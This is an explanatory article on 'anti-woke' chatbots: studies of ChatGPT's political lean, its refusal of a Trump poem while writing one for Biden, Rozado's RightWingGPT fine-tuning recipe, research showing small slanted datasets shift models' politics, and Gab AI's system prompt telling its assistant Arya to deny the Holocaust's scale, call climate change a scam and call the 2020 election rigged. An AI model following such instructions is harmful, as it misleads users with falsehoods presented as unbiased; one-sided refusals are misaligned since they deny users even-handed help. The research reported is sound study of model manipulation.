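# Chatbots marketed as anti-woke alternatives: RightWingGPT, TruthGPT, Grok and Gab AI

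## Why some chatbots were sold as alternatives to "woke" AI

OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that answers questions and writes text on request, on 30 November 2022. Within weeks, conservatives in the United States complained that its answers leaned left. Over the next fourteen months, three men tried to offer alternatives.

David Rozado, a researcher in New Zealand, made RightWingGPT as an experiment in February 2023. He retrained an OpenAI model on right-leaning answers and showed it to selected people in a private demo. Marginal Revolution's blog post *RightWingGPT* (2023) quotes him as saying he named it "half-jokingly". TruthGPT never got past an announcement. The Washington Times (2023) reported that Elon Musk told the Fox News host Tucker Carlson in April 2023 that he wanted to build a chatbot of that name. Musk's company xAI unveiled Grok in November 2023 for paying subscribers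 to X, his social network. Gab, a social network run by Andrew Torba with a far-right following, released its own chatbots in January 2024. According to Counter Extremism Project's *Extremist Content Online*, there were 81 characters, including Galileo, Charles Darwin and Adolf Hitler. "Anti-woke", the label that came to cover all of these, is a marketing term for products said to reject progressive norms on race, gender and speech.

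xAI has since changed both owner and name. It bought X in March 2025, and SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026. The business became SpaceXAI in July 2026 and SpaceX Super Intelligence in October, after President Trump told federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of AI. Most of Grok's history happened under the name xAI, which is still the least confusing one to use.

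### Where politics can enter a chatbot

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. OpenAI's *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?*, published in February 2023 amid the complaints, describes how the company builds one. It first trains a base model to predict the next word in billions of sentences from a large part of the internet. The model learns grammar, facts and some reasoning ability, along with some of the biases in those sentences. For GPT-3, an ancestor of ChatGPT, Brookings' *The politics of AI* reports that 60% of the training weight went to crawled web pages, 22% to curated web content, 16% to books and 3% to Wikipedia. A developer could change a model's politics by changing that mix, but would have to repeat the most expensive stage of building it.

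Fine-tuning is much cheaper than training a new model. The developer takes an existing model and trains it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. If the examples all support low taxes and traditional families, the model tends to show the same outlook when it answers questions outside the set. Rozado used this method to make RightWingGPT.

In human feedback training, workers (xAI calls them AI tutors) write or rate answers, and the developer adjusts the model towards the ones they prefer. OpenAI could not foresee every question, so it gave its reviewers guidelines for broad categories and relied on the model to generalise from their ratings. Either the reviewers' own preferences or the guidelines can give the model a political slant. OpenAI's guidelines told reviewers not to favour any political group. Kopytoff (2023) reported in *‘I can’t answer that’* that, on a subject like racism,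 the chatbot was supposed to describe other people's viewpoints without judging one group good or bad.

A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the operator places before every conversation, usually out of the user's sight. Edits to it take effect at once and don't alter the model, so an operator can change a chatbot's manners or politics in an afternoon. Most closed models have system prompts that block overtly political questions, according to *PoliticsBench* (2026), a paper on testing models' political values.

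Finally, retrieval can introduce slant. Some chatbots look up web pages or social media posts before answering and base the answer on what they find. The answer's slant then depends partly on that of the search results, and the same model can answer the same question differently a week later.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether a left-leaning answer came from the training text, a rater or a hidden instruction, and *PoliticsBench* still describes understanding of where the bias originates as limited. Researchers also often test a model through its API, the developer interface, which may lack the consumer app's system prompt and search tools, so their scores may not reflect what ordinary users see.

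### How a questionnaire turns answers into a position

A political orientation test is a questionnaire that places whoever answers it on a political scale. Researchers have used the Political Compass, online since 2001, more than any other such test on chatbots. It has 62 propositions, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people", and four possible replies from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. The result is a dot on a chart with two axes, one running from economic left to right and the other from socially libertarian to authoritarian. *More human than human* (Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rodrigues, 2023) gives a historical figure for each corner: Stalin for the authoritarian left, Churchill for the authoritarian right, Gandhi for the libertarian left and Hayek for the libertarian right.

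The site does not publish its scoring formula. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, recovered it by submitting 372 randomly completed questionnaires and fitting a linear model to the resulting coordinates. Each reply to a proposition is worth a fixed number of points on one axis, and the points add up to the position. Eighteen propositions count towards the economic axis, 43 towards the social axis, and one towards neither. Both axes run from −10 to +10, so each economic proposition carries more weight on average. Going from one extreme reply to the other moves the position by an average of 1.11 points for an economic proposition and 0.47 for a social one.

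Under this scoring, random answers land on average at the origin, so a model near the centre may be moderate or may be failing to respond to the content of the questions. A model that always picks "strongly disagree" scores about 0 on the economic axis and +4.36 on the social one, which looks firmly authoritarian but doesn't reflect any political views. The origin also doesn't represent the average voter of any particular country or decade.

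### The January 2023 tests of ChatGPT

Rozado gave ChatGPT four such quizzes soon after its launch and reported in Reason's *Where Does ChatGPT Fall on the Political Compass?* that all four placed its answers on the left. Two of the four results moved towards the centre on a version from 15 December. Rozado then ran a larger set of tests, reported in *The Political Biases of ChatGPT* (2023).

Rozado typed each question from 15 tests into ChatGPT, often adding "please choose one of the following" to push it into taking a side, and entered its replies in the tests. Fourteen results were left-leaning, and one, from the Nolan Test, was centrist. Rozado used the 9 January 2023 version of ChatGPT for every test except a Pew Research Center quiz. That version refused to answer some of the quiz's questions, so Rozado used the replies that the December version had given. Retaking tests by hand produced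 only mild variation, though OpenAI's usage limits kept Rozado from checking this on a larger scale.

*Danger in the Machine* (Rozado, 2023), a brief for the conservative Manhattan Institute, lists the positions behind the scores. ChatGPT's replies favoured abortion rights, a minimum wage, more immigration, legal marijuana and higher taxes on the wealthy, and opposed the death penalty. Yet when Rozado asked about its political orientation, ChatGPT mostly replied that it had none and was only providing neutral, factual information. These denials helped spread the finding as much as the scores did, because a chatbot with a declared editorial line would have been easier to dismiss.

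Rozado offered several possible causes of the bias. The training text probably came in large part from news organisations, universities and social media platforms, whose staff lean left. The human raters might have been unrepresentative, or their instructions slanted. The design of the model and its filters might also have contributed, intentionally or not. Brookings thought human feedback was perhaps the much larger source, and quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying he was "most nervous about" the raters' bias. Rozado did not claim to have settled the matter, and nobody outside OpenAI had the data to do so.

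### Whether a questionnaire can measure a chatbot

The standard objection to these tests is that they were built for people, who have fairly settled opinions, while a model may have none. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, found that ten of the twelve earlier papers using the Political Compass on language models had relied on forced choice, a prompt that forbids hedging and demands one option. When they gave ten models the same propositions without forcing a choice, three of the four GPT models gave no usable answers, and even the most compliant model failed to give one for about a quarter of the propositions. Instead, the models mostly replied that they could not hold opinions, and often then presented the case for both sides.

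Wording mattered too, even under forced choice. GPT-3.5 scored (−1.5, −1.9) when the prompt asked how it "perceives" each proposition, and (−3.2, −4.4) when the prompt asked it to "state" its opinion. Those positions are further apart than Joe Biden's and Donald Trump's on the test's own 2020 chart. When Röttger and colleagues asked for responses closer to real use, such as a blog post taking a clear stance, GPT-3.5 switched from mostly agreeing to mostly disagreeing on 19 of the 62 propositions. About two thirds of its changes on the economic questions were to the right.

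A dispute over one prominent paper shows how badly tests of a chatbot's politics can go wrong. Motoki and colleagues asked each Political Compass question 100 times in shuffled order and found that ChatGPT's default answers resembled the ones it gave when impersonating a Democrat. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied in AI as Normal Technology's *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?* that the paper had tested an older model that ChatGPT did not use. When they asked ChatGPT the 62 questions without forcing a choice, GPT-4 declined to give an opinion on 84% of them and GPT-3.5 on 53%. They also relayed Colin Fraser's more damaging finding that swapping the order in which the prompt mentioned Democrats and Republicans made the model side with Republicans most of the time.

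The left lean is probably real. The two models that Röttger and colleagues tested for wording stayed in the libertarian-left quarter of the chart under all ten phrasings, though their positions within it shifted. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the Political Compass because Rozado (2024) found the same direction of bias across different questionnaires. Debevc and colleagues averaged over 300 variations of language, wording and format for each of eight newer models, and most still leaned libertarian-left. The lean also appears in evidence that does not rely on models filling in questionnaires. *PoliticsBench* reports that when Westwood and colleagues had people judge the answers of 24 models, nearly all the models came out as left-leaning. The direction of the January 2023 result therefore holds up well, but its size does not, and neither shows how ChatGPT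 would handle a student's essay on tax policy.

### What critics meant by "woke", and what defenders replied

Few of the people complaining had read about questionnaires. *Is ChatGPT 'woke'?* (2023), a USA Today article, traces the charge to a piece in National Review, after which conservatives began quizzing the chatbot and posting its replies. In the example that spread furthest, ChatGPT declined to write a poem admiring Donald Trump, saying it had no political bias, but wrote one about Joe Biden that called him "a leader with a heart of gold". Fox Business' *ChatGPT 'woke bias'* reproduced both results and a refusal to argue for using more fossil fuels. It could not reproduce another widely shared reply, which had defined "woman" in terms of gender identity, because ChatGPT now answered "an adult human female". ChatGPT varies its wording, so a single screenshot is weak evidence, but Brookings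 also got the Trump refusal and the Biden poem in mid-April. In early May, it found that ChatGPT would write the Trump poem too.

Rozado ran a more systematic test of OpenAI's content filter, a separate model that flags hateful text. In *Danger in the Machine*, he combined 356 negative adjectives with 19 sentence templates and changed only the group being insulted. The filter flagged insults to women more often than the same insults to men, and insults to liberals more often than the same insults to conservatives.

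Semafor's *ChatGPT's creators can't figure out why it won't talk about Trump* distinguished the charge that OpenAI staff had deliberately installed refusals on certain subjects from the charge that they had programmed ChatGPT's answers to lean left. Critics tended to conflate the two. By July 2023 a writer in The American Mind (2023), a conservative magazine, wanted to drop "woke" as too subjective, and reduced the complaint to outputs that skewed left more often than right. Anyone can test that claim, and it does not assume that the bias was deliberate.

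OpenAI denied that the bias was intentional, writing that political bias that emerged from training was among the "bugs, not features", but conceded that many of the complaints had been valid. People at the company told Semafor that no rule or training singled out Trump. Raters may have marked down incendiary text, which is common in online writing about Trump, and the model may have learned to avoid his name as a result. Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, told USA Today that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to avoid charged topics and to be careful about marginalised groups. The company wanted to avoid a repeat of Tay, the Microsoft chatbot that had begun posting racial slurs in 2016. In the same article, Jake Denton of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, accepted that no such software can be neutral but said OpenAI had "overcorrected".

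Both sides accepted that the answers leaned politically, but they disagreed about whether anyone had intended this and what to do about it. Rozado wanted chatbots to give balanced arguments on questions of value, while Torba wanted a rival chatbot. Thalen reported in *‘Based AI’* that Torba had called on fellow Christians to enter the "AI arms race". GNET (2024), a research network on extremism and technology, dates that call to January 2023.

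### Main events

- 30 November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- January 2023: Rozado gives ChatGPT the larger battery of political tests. Torba calls for a Christian alternative.
- February 2023: The Trump and Biden poems go viral. OpenAI publishes part of its reviewer guidelines, and Rozado introduces RightWingGPT.
- 9 March 2023: Musk founds xAI, which he announces publicly on 12 July.
- 17 April 2023: Fox News airs the interview in which Musk proposes TruthGPT.
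- 4 November 2023: xAI unveils Grok.
- 23 January 2024: Gab releases its chatbot characters.
- 28 March 2025: xAI acquires X.
- 8 July 2025: After an update, Grok posts praise of Adolf Hitler on X.
- 12 September 2025: xAI lays off 500 of the workers who annotate data for Grok's training.
- 27 October 2025: xAI launches Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia that Grok writes.
- 2 February 2026: SpaceX acquires xAI.
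- July 2026: xAI becomes SpaceXAI.
- October 2026: SpaceXAI becomes SpaceX Super Intelligence, the name it still carried in November.

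## RightWingGPT: changing a model's politics with a small training set

In January 2023, David Rozado tested ChatGPT and found that its political answers were left of center. The following month he fine-tuned a closely related model to answer political questions as an American conservative might, to show how easily someone could do it.

### The February 2023 recipe

Rozado made RightWingGPT by fine-tuning Davinci, a relative of ChatGPT, through OpenAI's API, not by retraining ChatGPT itself. He placed Davinci in the GPT-3 family in his first post, which Marginal Revolution quotes, and in the GPT-3.5 family in his March 2023 brief for the Manhattan Institute. In both, he wrote that Davinci and ChatGPT had a very recent common ancestor.

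Next he chose the model's politics. He wanted it to support the traditional family and Christian morality, oppose legalising drugs, and favour low taxes, little regulation and free markets. It was also meant to be patriotic and to support a hawkish foreign policy, with bigger defence budgets and independence from the UN Security Council. Finally, he wanted it to accept some loss of civil liberties in return for protection from crime and terrorism.

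According to the first post, as quoted in the online forum thread *The Crazy Years*, he then collected 354 right-leaning answers to questions from 11 political orientation tests and 489 longer answers to political questions and comments. He selected and edited them by hand. Some reflected common views among Republican voters, and others drew on conservative and free-market thinkers such as Thomas Sowell, Milton Friedman, William F. Buckley, G. K. Chesterton and Roger Scruton.

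That made 843 examples. To get more, Rozado had another OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, reword the questions and answers, which brought the total to 5,282 pairs, or about six for each original. Rewording adds no new opinions, but it presents each one in several phrasings, so the model is less likely to learn a particular sentence instead of the view it expresses.

The March brief repeats the 354 test answers but mentions only 224 long-form ones instead of 489, and neither account explains the difference. Both counts are plausible, since 5,282 pairs would mean about six versions of each example with the higher count and about nine with the lower. Rozado may have trimmed the set and trained the model again before the brief came out, or one of the figures may be a mistake. The 489 is better documented because it comes with a total. With either count, he needed fewer than 900 hand-picked answers.

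Rozado evaluated the model with political orientation tests that he had kept out of the training data. A right-wing score on the training tests might have shown only that the model could repeat answers it had already seen. It consistently scored right of centre on the new tests. But political questionnaires tend to cover the same subjects, such as taxes, abortion and crime, so this result is little evidence of how the model would answer on subjects that the training data never touched. Everyone he invited to a private demo agreed that the model leaned right, but this is weaker evidence, because he chose them himself and the brief doesn't give their number.

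Rozado put the computing cost of trying out, training and testing the model at less than $300. That figure excludes his own time, hosting, and the far larger sum OpenAI had spent building Davinci. Rozado could not afford to run the model for the general public, so he offered access to researchers who asked for it.

### Why ChatGPT's mirror image was authoritarian

Rozado chose these positions to make RightWingGPT roughly a mirror image of ChatGPT on a chart with an economic and a social axis. He reflected ChatGPT's position across the diagonal from top left to bottom right (the line y = −x). The more obvious choice, reflecting it across the vertical axis, would have swapped left and right without changing the social score.

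Reflecting a point across the fold swaps its two scores and reverses their signs, so (x, y) becomes (−y, −x). For example, a hypothetical model at (−5, −4) is five points to the economic left and four points towards the libertarian end of the social axis. Its mirror image is at (4, 5), which is economically right-wing and socially authoritarian. The midpoint between the two positions, (−0.5, 0.5), lies on the fold, as expected for a reflection.

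Reflecting the same model across the vertical axis would have put it at (5, −4), in the corner for people who want free markets and wide personal liberty. That position is familiar on the American right, but it is opposite to ChatGPT's on only one axis. ChatGPT's answers leaned libertarian as well as left, so a model that opposed it on both axes had to be authoritarian as well as right-wing. The authoritarianism came from Rozado's design and is not evidence that conservative writing makes a model more authoritarian. Friedman, one of the thinkers he drew on, argued for legalising drugs, which RightWingGPT was supposed to oppose.

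The fold suits ChatGPT because both its scores were negative and of similar size, but it would not produce an opposite for every model. A model at (−5, 5), on the authoritarian left, lies on the fold and would not move. For *The political preferences of LLMs* (2024), Rozado later gave the Political Compass to 24 chatbots, whose scores averaged (−3.69, −4.19). Folding moves that point to (4.19, 3.69), which is half a point on each axis from (3.69, 4.19), where reversing both signs would put it.

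### The larger left, right and "depolarizing" models

For the 2024 paper, Rozado built three bigger models from gpt-3.5-turbo, a newer OpenAI model. He chose magazines by their AllSides ratings, which label publications by political leaning, and added excerpts from books. He also had gpt-3.5-turbo write answers with the slant he wanted. He ran two training passes over each set. The table gives the amount of text in tokens, the words and parts of words that a model processes.

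| Model | Text snippets | Tokens | Sources besides machine-written answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeftWingGPT | 34,434 | 7.6 million | Magazines such as *The Atlantic* and *The New Yorker*; writers such as Bill McKibben and Joseph Stiglitz |
| RightWingGPT | 31,848 | 6.8 million | Magazines such as *National Review* and *The American Conservative*; writers such as Roger Scruton and Thomas Sowell |
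| DepolarizingGPT | 14,293 | 17.1 million | The Institute for Cultural Evolution, a think tank, and *Developmental Politics*, a book by its cofounder Steve McIntosh |

The new RightWingGPT had about six times as many training examples as the first. DepolarizingGPT had the fewest snippets but the most text, because its snippets averaged about 1,200 tokens, compared with just over 200 for the other two models. Mowshowitz (2024), in *How Chatbots became Political*, put the total cost of training the left and right models at about $2,000, which is several times the 2023 figure but still an amount a hobbyist could afford.

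Rozado gave all three models the 11 questionnaires he had used on the commercial chatbots. RightWingGPT's answers moved to the right and LeftWingGPT's moved to the left by a similar amount. DepolarizingGPT's answers were closer to the centre on average. Rozado thought its individual answers were moderate, as he had intended, rather than a mix of left-wing and right-wing ones that cancelled out.

In *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, Rozado (2025) tested LeftWingGPT and RightWingGPT on longer writing. He had models write policy recommendations and comments on public figures, then compared their wording with 1,000 two-word phrases that Democrats in Congress use much more than Republicans do, such as "gun violence", and 1,000 that Republicans favour, such as "southern border". LeftWingGPT's wording was strongly Democratic, but RightWingGPT's was only slightly Republican. RightWingGPT's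 policy advice and its tone towards 290 public figures did fit the intended slant.

Rozado suggested that Republican phrases may simply be rarer in everyday English, though he called this speculative. The training may also have changed RightWingGPT's conclusions more than its vocabulary, since it began as a left-leaning model. Whatever the reason, the two models looked more symmetrical on the questionnaires than in their writing.

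### PoliTune and the form of the examples

Rozado's larger models learned from magazine articles, books and machine-written answers together, so his results can't show which of these had the most effect. In *PoliTune*, Agiza, Mostagir and Reda (2024) looked more closely at the form of the training text. They took right-leaning posts from Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network, and left-leaning ones from political forums on Reddit. They trained Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B, two fairly small models that anyone can download.

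They first had a larger model, Llama3-70B, score each post from 0 to 3 for how clearly it expressed the wanted ideology, and used the scores to discard unsuitable posts. Llama3-70B then wrote a question or instruction that each remaining post could plausibly answer, which gave them 9,000 right-leaning and 11,000 left-leaning pairs. Because social media posts are often badly argued, they also had Llama3-70B write two cleaner answers to some of the questions, one with the wanted slant and one against it. This produced 2,800 right-leaning and 2,300 left-leaning examples, which they used to train the smaller model to make the wanted answer more likely and the other less likely.

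Some of these examples concerned which sources to trust. For a question about checking sources on geopolitical history, the desired right-wing answer named the Heritage Foundation, the Cato Institute, Fox News and Breitbart, while the undesired answer named *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and the BBC. A model trained on enough such pairs may show the same preference on questions that aren't obviously political.

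A model trained on raw posts without the added questions moved inefficiently on the Political Compass, while models trained on the question-and-answer pairs moved in the intended direction. The cleaner pairs also produced more coherent answers. This fits Rozado's first method, in which every example was a question or comment with a reply. A developer who trained a model on a year of partisan posts alone might get a much smaller political shift for the effort.

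The evaluation was rougher than the method. Agiza and colleagues scored the models from 0 (strongly left) to 20 (strongly right) by having GPT-4 grade their replies to five prompts, two of which were identical. The sample answers are also uneven. The right-tuned Mistral called public education "a joke", as intended, but the left-tuned one described itself as a libertarian and ended its reply with a stray fragment. A tuned Llama model whose other replies leaned left strongly agreed that controlling inflation matters more than controlling unemployment, a view usually associated with the right. It justified this as a way to a more equitable economy, but a questionnaire would record only the agreement.

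In Brown University's *Researchers show how AI tools can be tuned*, Reda described the effort as "about a day on a laptop computer". The experiments actually ran on one data-centre graphics card, which is still modest equipment. Agiza and colleagues reduced the computing needed by training a small set of added parameters and leaving the original model unchanged.

Political tuning can also make a model more willing to take sides, which a forced-choice test would miss. In *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025) compared left-tuned, right-tuned and ordinary versions of GPT-3.5 and a small Llama model. They gave each version 105 political prompts 105 times, let it answer freely and counted refusals separately. The ordinary versions often avoided taking a position, so the change RightWingGPT's users noticed most might have been that it expressed opinions.

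### How far a slant spreads

A model can pick up a slant from even less data than Rozado used. *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?* (2024) found that 100 slanted question-and-answer pairs were enough to shift a model's answers across topics. The effect persisted when slanted examples made up just 2% of the training data, few enough that someone checking a sample could easily miss them. GPT-3.5 was more susceptible than the smaller Llama-2-7B.

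Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, measured in more detail how a slant trained on one subject spreads to others. They prepared right-leaning, left-leaning and balanced answers to the same 200 economics questions, all in dry academic prose, and fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4.1 on each set. A language model then rated the slant of each copy's answers on other subjects. The right-tuned copy moved right on most of them, including criminal justice and the environment, and the left-tuned copy moved left. Shifts on everyday matters such as holidays and food were smaller. Answers about whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing, included as a check, barely changed.

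To see whether training was necessary, Graham and colleagues also put five of the examples into the instructions of an ordinary GPT-4.1. This reproduced most of the shift on economics, but five right-leaning examples reproduced little of it on other subjects. An operator who wants a slant on one topic could therefore get most of the effect with a few examples in the prompt, but fine-tuning spreads the slant further to topics the examples never mention.

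The training also brought out views that the examples did not contain. Graham and colleagues asked the models open questions about their opinions of various groups of people. The right-tuned copy gave extreme answers 28% of the time, and the ordinary model never did. On a scale of extremity from 0 to 1, the right-tuned copy scored 0.28 on prompts probing for hard-right views, against 0.09 for the ordinary model, and 0.31 on prompts probing for hard-left views, against 0.11. So the training seems to have weakened the model's general restraint as well as moving its politics to the right. Rozado's questionnaires could not have detected this, because they offer only fixed replies.

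Developers also cannot always predict how fine-tuning will change a model's politics. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) trained one model to prefer coastal sports teams and another to prefer Southern ones, expecting the first to become more liberal and the second more conservative. Both models gave political answers quite different from the original model's but usually similar to each other's, and neither leaned clearly liberal or conservative.

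### How well a slant lasts

Developers rarely train a model on politics alone, so it matters whether a slant survives when the training data also includes ordinary material. Graham and colleagues retrained their economics models with one general-purpose example for every slanted one. The left-leaning version kept about half its shift and still differed significantly from the ordinary model in all ten categories they checked, while the right-leaning version did so in only two. They tested no other way of reducing the slant. Mixing in ordinary data during training is also different from retraining a finished model, so how long a slant would last through later updates is still unknown.

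The size of the effect also depends on the model and the measure. On Gemma-3, a smaller Google model, the average shift across subjects was 0.04 to the right and 0.09 to the left, compared with 0.19 and 0.17 on GPT-4.1. Changes were also small on OpinionsQA, a multiple-choice benchmark scored without a model judge, where GPT-4.1's partisan score went from 0.05 to 0.01 after right-leaning training and to 0.07 after left-leaning training. The scores moved in the direction of the training, but a user asking ordinary survey questions might not notice much difference.

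A small training set may be enough to change a model's politics because the model can already argue for either side. gpt-3.5-turbo leaned left, yet it could write right-wing training answers for Rozado on request. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) argues that training a model to behave well changes its outputs only shallowly and leaves its internal partisan structure intact. If that is right, a small training set only has to make conservative answers the default, rather than teach the model conservatism.

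### What this says about OpenAI's intentions

Rozado showed that it is easy to give a model a political slant in either direction, but not that OpenAI had done so on purpose. OpenAI could have used the same method, but the ease of it also makes an accident more likely, since companies fine-tune chatbots on many examples for reasons unrelated to politics. Rozado himself cautioned readers against taking the 2024 results as evidence that developers deliberately inject political preferences. He suggested that raters' instructions or prevailing cultural norms might shape answers on ordinary subjects, and that models might then generalise from these to politics.

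The experiments by Graham and colleagues make that explanation more credible. They trained GPT-4.1 on 50 answers to workplace questions about hiring, performance reviews and similar topics. The answers read like advice from a human-resources consultant, but they tended to describe individual problems as structural and to focus on the affected employee's perspective. This training moved the model's politics left about 90% as far as training on 200 openly left-leaning economics answers did. Graham and colleagues chose that framing, so the data was not neutral, but a company could easily commission similar advice without thinking of it as political.

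Evidence on when the lean appears also doesn't show whether it is intentional. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) compared base models from three families with the versions trained to follow instructions. All three moved sharply left during that training. On questions from a 2022 survey of American voters, they then scored about −2.75, close to the average of −3.06 for strong Democrats. Base models likewise scored near the centre on Rozado's questionnaires, but their answers were so often incoherent that he called the result inconclusive. In his later tests on longer writing, base models leaned mildly left.

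The training text may therefore also contribute. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026) cites work by Ceron and colleagues, who classified the political content of models' training data and found that most of it leaned left, both in the text for base models and in the material for later training. Rozado also suggested that other developers may have trained their models on ChatGPT's answers, giving those models its lean, but he doubted that this could explain every model he tested.

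Models from the same company didn't always share the same politics. As Mowshowitz pointed out, when Rozado gave three Meta models the questionnaire, one scored as "Establishment Liberal" and another as "Ambivalent Right". One would also expect more agreement if companies were setting their models' politics on purpose. This doesn't rule out deliberate bias at OpenAI, but it suggests that developers had less control over the result than their critics assumed.

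### Rozado's warning and his case for neutrality

Rozado built RightWingGPT to illustrate "that politically aligned AI systems are dangerous", according to Kearns in *Q+A*, an interview for the conservative site Campus Reform. He did not want people to use it as their everyday chatbot. In the March 2023 brief he predicted that people would choose chatbots that confirmed their views and abandon those that didn't, which would leave each side in its own echo chamber and make society more polarised. He had not tested this prediction on users, and his evidence covered only how cheaply someone could build such chatbots.

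Rozado's remedy was for chatbots to treat questions of fact and value differently. A chatbot should say that vaccines do not cause autism, because the evidence supports that. It should not take a side on abortion, immigration quotas or the death penalty, which evidence alone can't decide, but should offer reliable sources and a range of legitimate views. Rozado also objected to chatbots claiming to be neutral while leaning one way. He wanted developers to be open about how their systems work, and outside institutions to publish report cards on the systems' biases.

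This is a reasonable standard for the clear cases, but many political arguments mix facts and values. Evidence can partly settle whether a minimum wage reduces employment, but not whether the policy is worth any job losses, and someone still has to decide which views count as legitimate. *Political Neutrality in AI is Impossible* (2025) argues that true neutrality is neither feasible nor always desirable, though developers can and should try to approximate it. Graham and colleagues ran into a version of this problem when they trained GPT-4.1 on economics answers written to be balanced and its politics moved to the right. The answers may have leaned right, or GPT-4.1 may have leaned left before the training, and the measurement doesn't show which.

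Rozado's position seems to have shifted a little. In *How artificial intelligence can be used to reduce polarization*, Rozado and McIntosh wrote that bias "always exists" and that showing it was better than denying it. Their public chatbot, also called DepolarizingGPT, replies to each prompt with a left-wing answer, a right-wing answer and one meant to integrate the two. The integrating answer has its own slant, because it follows the philosophy of the institute McIntosh cofounded, which aims to combine progressive, modernist and traditional values. Rozado and McIntosh admitted that some of these answers fall short of that goal.

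## Gab AI: writing the beliefs into the chatbot's instructions

Rozado changed a model's politics by retraining it. Gab, Andrew Torba's social network, used a simpler method in January 2024 and wrote the opinions it wanted into the chatbot's standing instructions, or system prompt. This costs almost nothing and leaves a written record of what the operator wanted, so Gab's intentions are much clearer than OpenAI's.

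### Torba's case for a Christian AI

In a January 2023 blog post, Torba wrote that Gab had experimented with several AI systems and that every one was "skewed with a liberal/globalist/talmudic/satanic worldview", as Thalen reported. The Talmud is a central text of Judaism, so the accusation included Jews. Torba wanted a system that was "based", internet slang for being unapologetic about unpopular opinions. It would have no hate speech filters and would not distort "historical and Biblical Truth". If Christians failed to build it, he argued, their enemies would again control the distribution of information and suppress the word of God.

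Torba asked for a chatbot that had no filters and also upheld biblical truth. Without filters, it would write whatever its users requested, including attacks on Christianity. To make it uphold biblical truth, someone would have to decide what that truth was and keep the model's answers consistent with it.

Torba may not have seen a conflict, because he seems to have thought that an unrestricted AI would arrive at his views by itself. *Navigating Far-Right Extremism in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Koblentz-Stenzler, 2024) describes a belief that far-right users call Tay's Law, after Microsoft's 2016 chatbot. According to this belief, any sufficiently advanced AI will become a white supremacist. Torba similarly wrote that AI had repeatedly turned right-wing overnight and that Silicon Valley was spending billions to stop it from happening again.

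Tay is poor evidence for this, because users of a 4chan message board had organised to feed it offensive material, which it learned to repeat. Microsoft switched it off within 16 hours. The base models Rozado tested, which had not yet had the training Torba blamed, scored near the centre or mildly left.

### From an image generator to 91 characters

Gab's first AI product was an image generator called Gabby, whose launch Vice covered in February 2023. Users sent a description to Gabby's profile by direct message, and the software created an image. Gab promised to follow it with an alternative to ChatGPT, which Thalen said was what Gab's users really wanted.

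By then a small company no longer had to build a language model from scratch. Meta released its LLaMA model to selected people in February 2023, and within a week someone leaked it on 4chan. Koblentz-Stenzler found far-right users swapping tutorials on adapting such models and removing their safeguards. Gab's chatbots probably run on openly available models too. On his podcast, Torba spoke of "our own model that is uncensored", which could mean a downloaded model that Gab had altered.

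Blue Square Alliance Against Hate's *Gab AI* (2025) states that Gab's model learned from posts on Gab, but also that there is no public information about how Gab trained it. The claim about Gab posts is therefore a reasonable guess.

Gab launched with 81 chatbot characters in January 2024. WIRED counted 91 in February, and Blue Square Alliance Against Hate later put the number above 100. The characters included historical figures, political types such as a communist and a follower of the white supremacist streamer Nick Fuentes, and characters from internet memes. Gab labelled several of them as parodies. According to ReadWrite's *Gab's 91 chatbots spout extremist rhetoric*, which summarises WIRED's report, the Hitler and Trump characters had no such label. Gab's default assistant, Arya, was not based on any famous person.

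### How a persona prompt works

A language model predicts each word from all the text before it, including the system prompt and the user's question. If the system prompt identifies the speaker as Charles Darwin, words that would suit Darwin become more likely.

The model's training text already included Darwin's books and a great deal of writing about him, so a sentence or two of instructions is enough to make it imitate him. The same model can play all 91 of Gab's characters, so Gab did not need to train a separate one for each. Adding a new character takes a paragraph of writing.

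A model imitating a character draws on whatever people have written about that character, accurate or not, plus anything the operator adds. An operator can rely on the training text to supply a historical figure's views, but Arya had no biography, so Gab had to spell out Arya's opinions.

### What Gab told Arya to believe

WIRED published parts of Arya's system prompt in February 2024. In the prompt, Gab told the model that it was uncensored and unbiased, then listed beliefs for it to hold. ReadWrite reproduces one line as "You believe climate change is a scam". Gab also told the model to believe that accounts of the Holocaust were exaggerated and that the 2020 US presidential election was rigged. It told the model to oppose vaccines, with a separate line for COVID-19 vaccines.

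Unlike most of the positions Rozado gave RightWingGPT, such as support for low taxes or traditional families, these beliefs contradict established facts. Nazi Germany murdered about six million Jews, human activity is warming the climate, and Donald Trump lost the 2020 election. Gab's instructions therefore fail Rozado's standard on questions of fact, where it should be easiest to meet.

The instructions also contradict each other. An unbiased assistant asked about fraud in the 2020 election would have to consider the recounts and court cases before reaching a conclusion, but Gab had already supplied one. The model can follow both instructions only by presenting Gab's answer as the unbiased one, which would mislead any user who hadn't seen the prompt.

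"Uncensored" doesn't fit well with the list either. The word describes which subjects a model will discuss, not what it concludes about them, so an uncensored model should be willing to write a strong defence of vaccines. If Torba had been right about unrestricted AI, Gab would only have needed to remove the filters. Gab presumably wrote the opinions into the instructions because the model did not produce them without being told to.

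With instructions like these, the chatbot's answer can depend heavily on how the user words the question. Someone who asks Arya for its opinion of climate change will be asking about something the prompt covers almost directly. But if a parent asks Arya to explain to a ten-year-old why summers are getting hotter, it may well give the ordinary scientific explanation, which is the most common one in its training text.

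Torba defended the product in an email to WIRED, which ReadWrite quotes, calling Gab's platform "unbiased and uncensored in that it allows various views to be presented", including views that dispute mainstream accounts. "Clearly, we have built something people want," he added. "Deal with it." He did not dispute the wording of the prompt.

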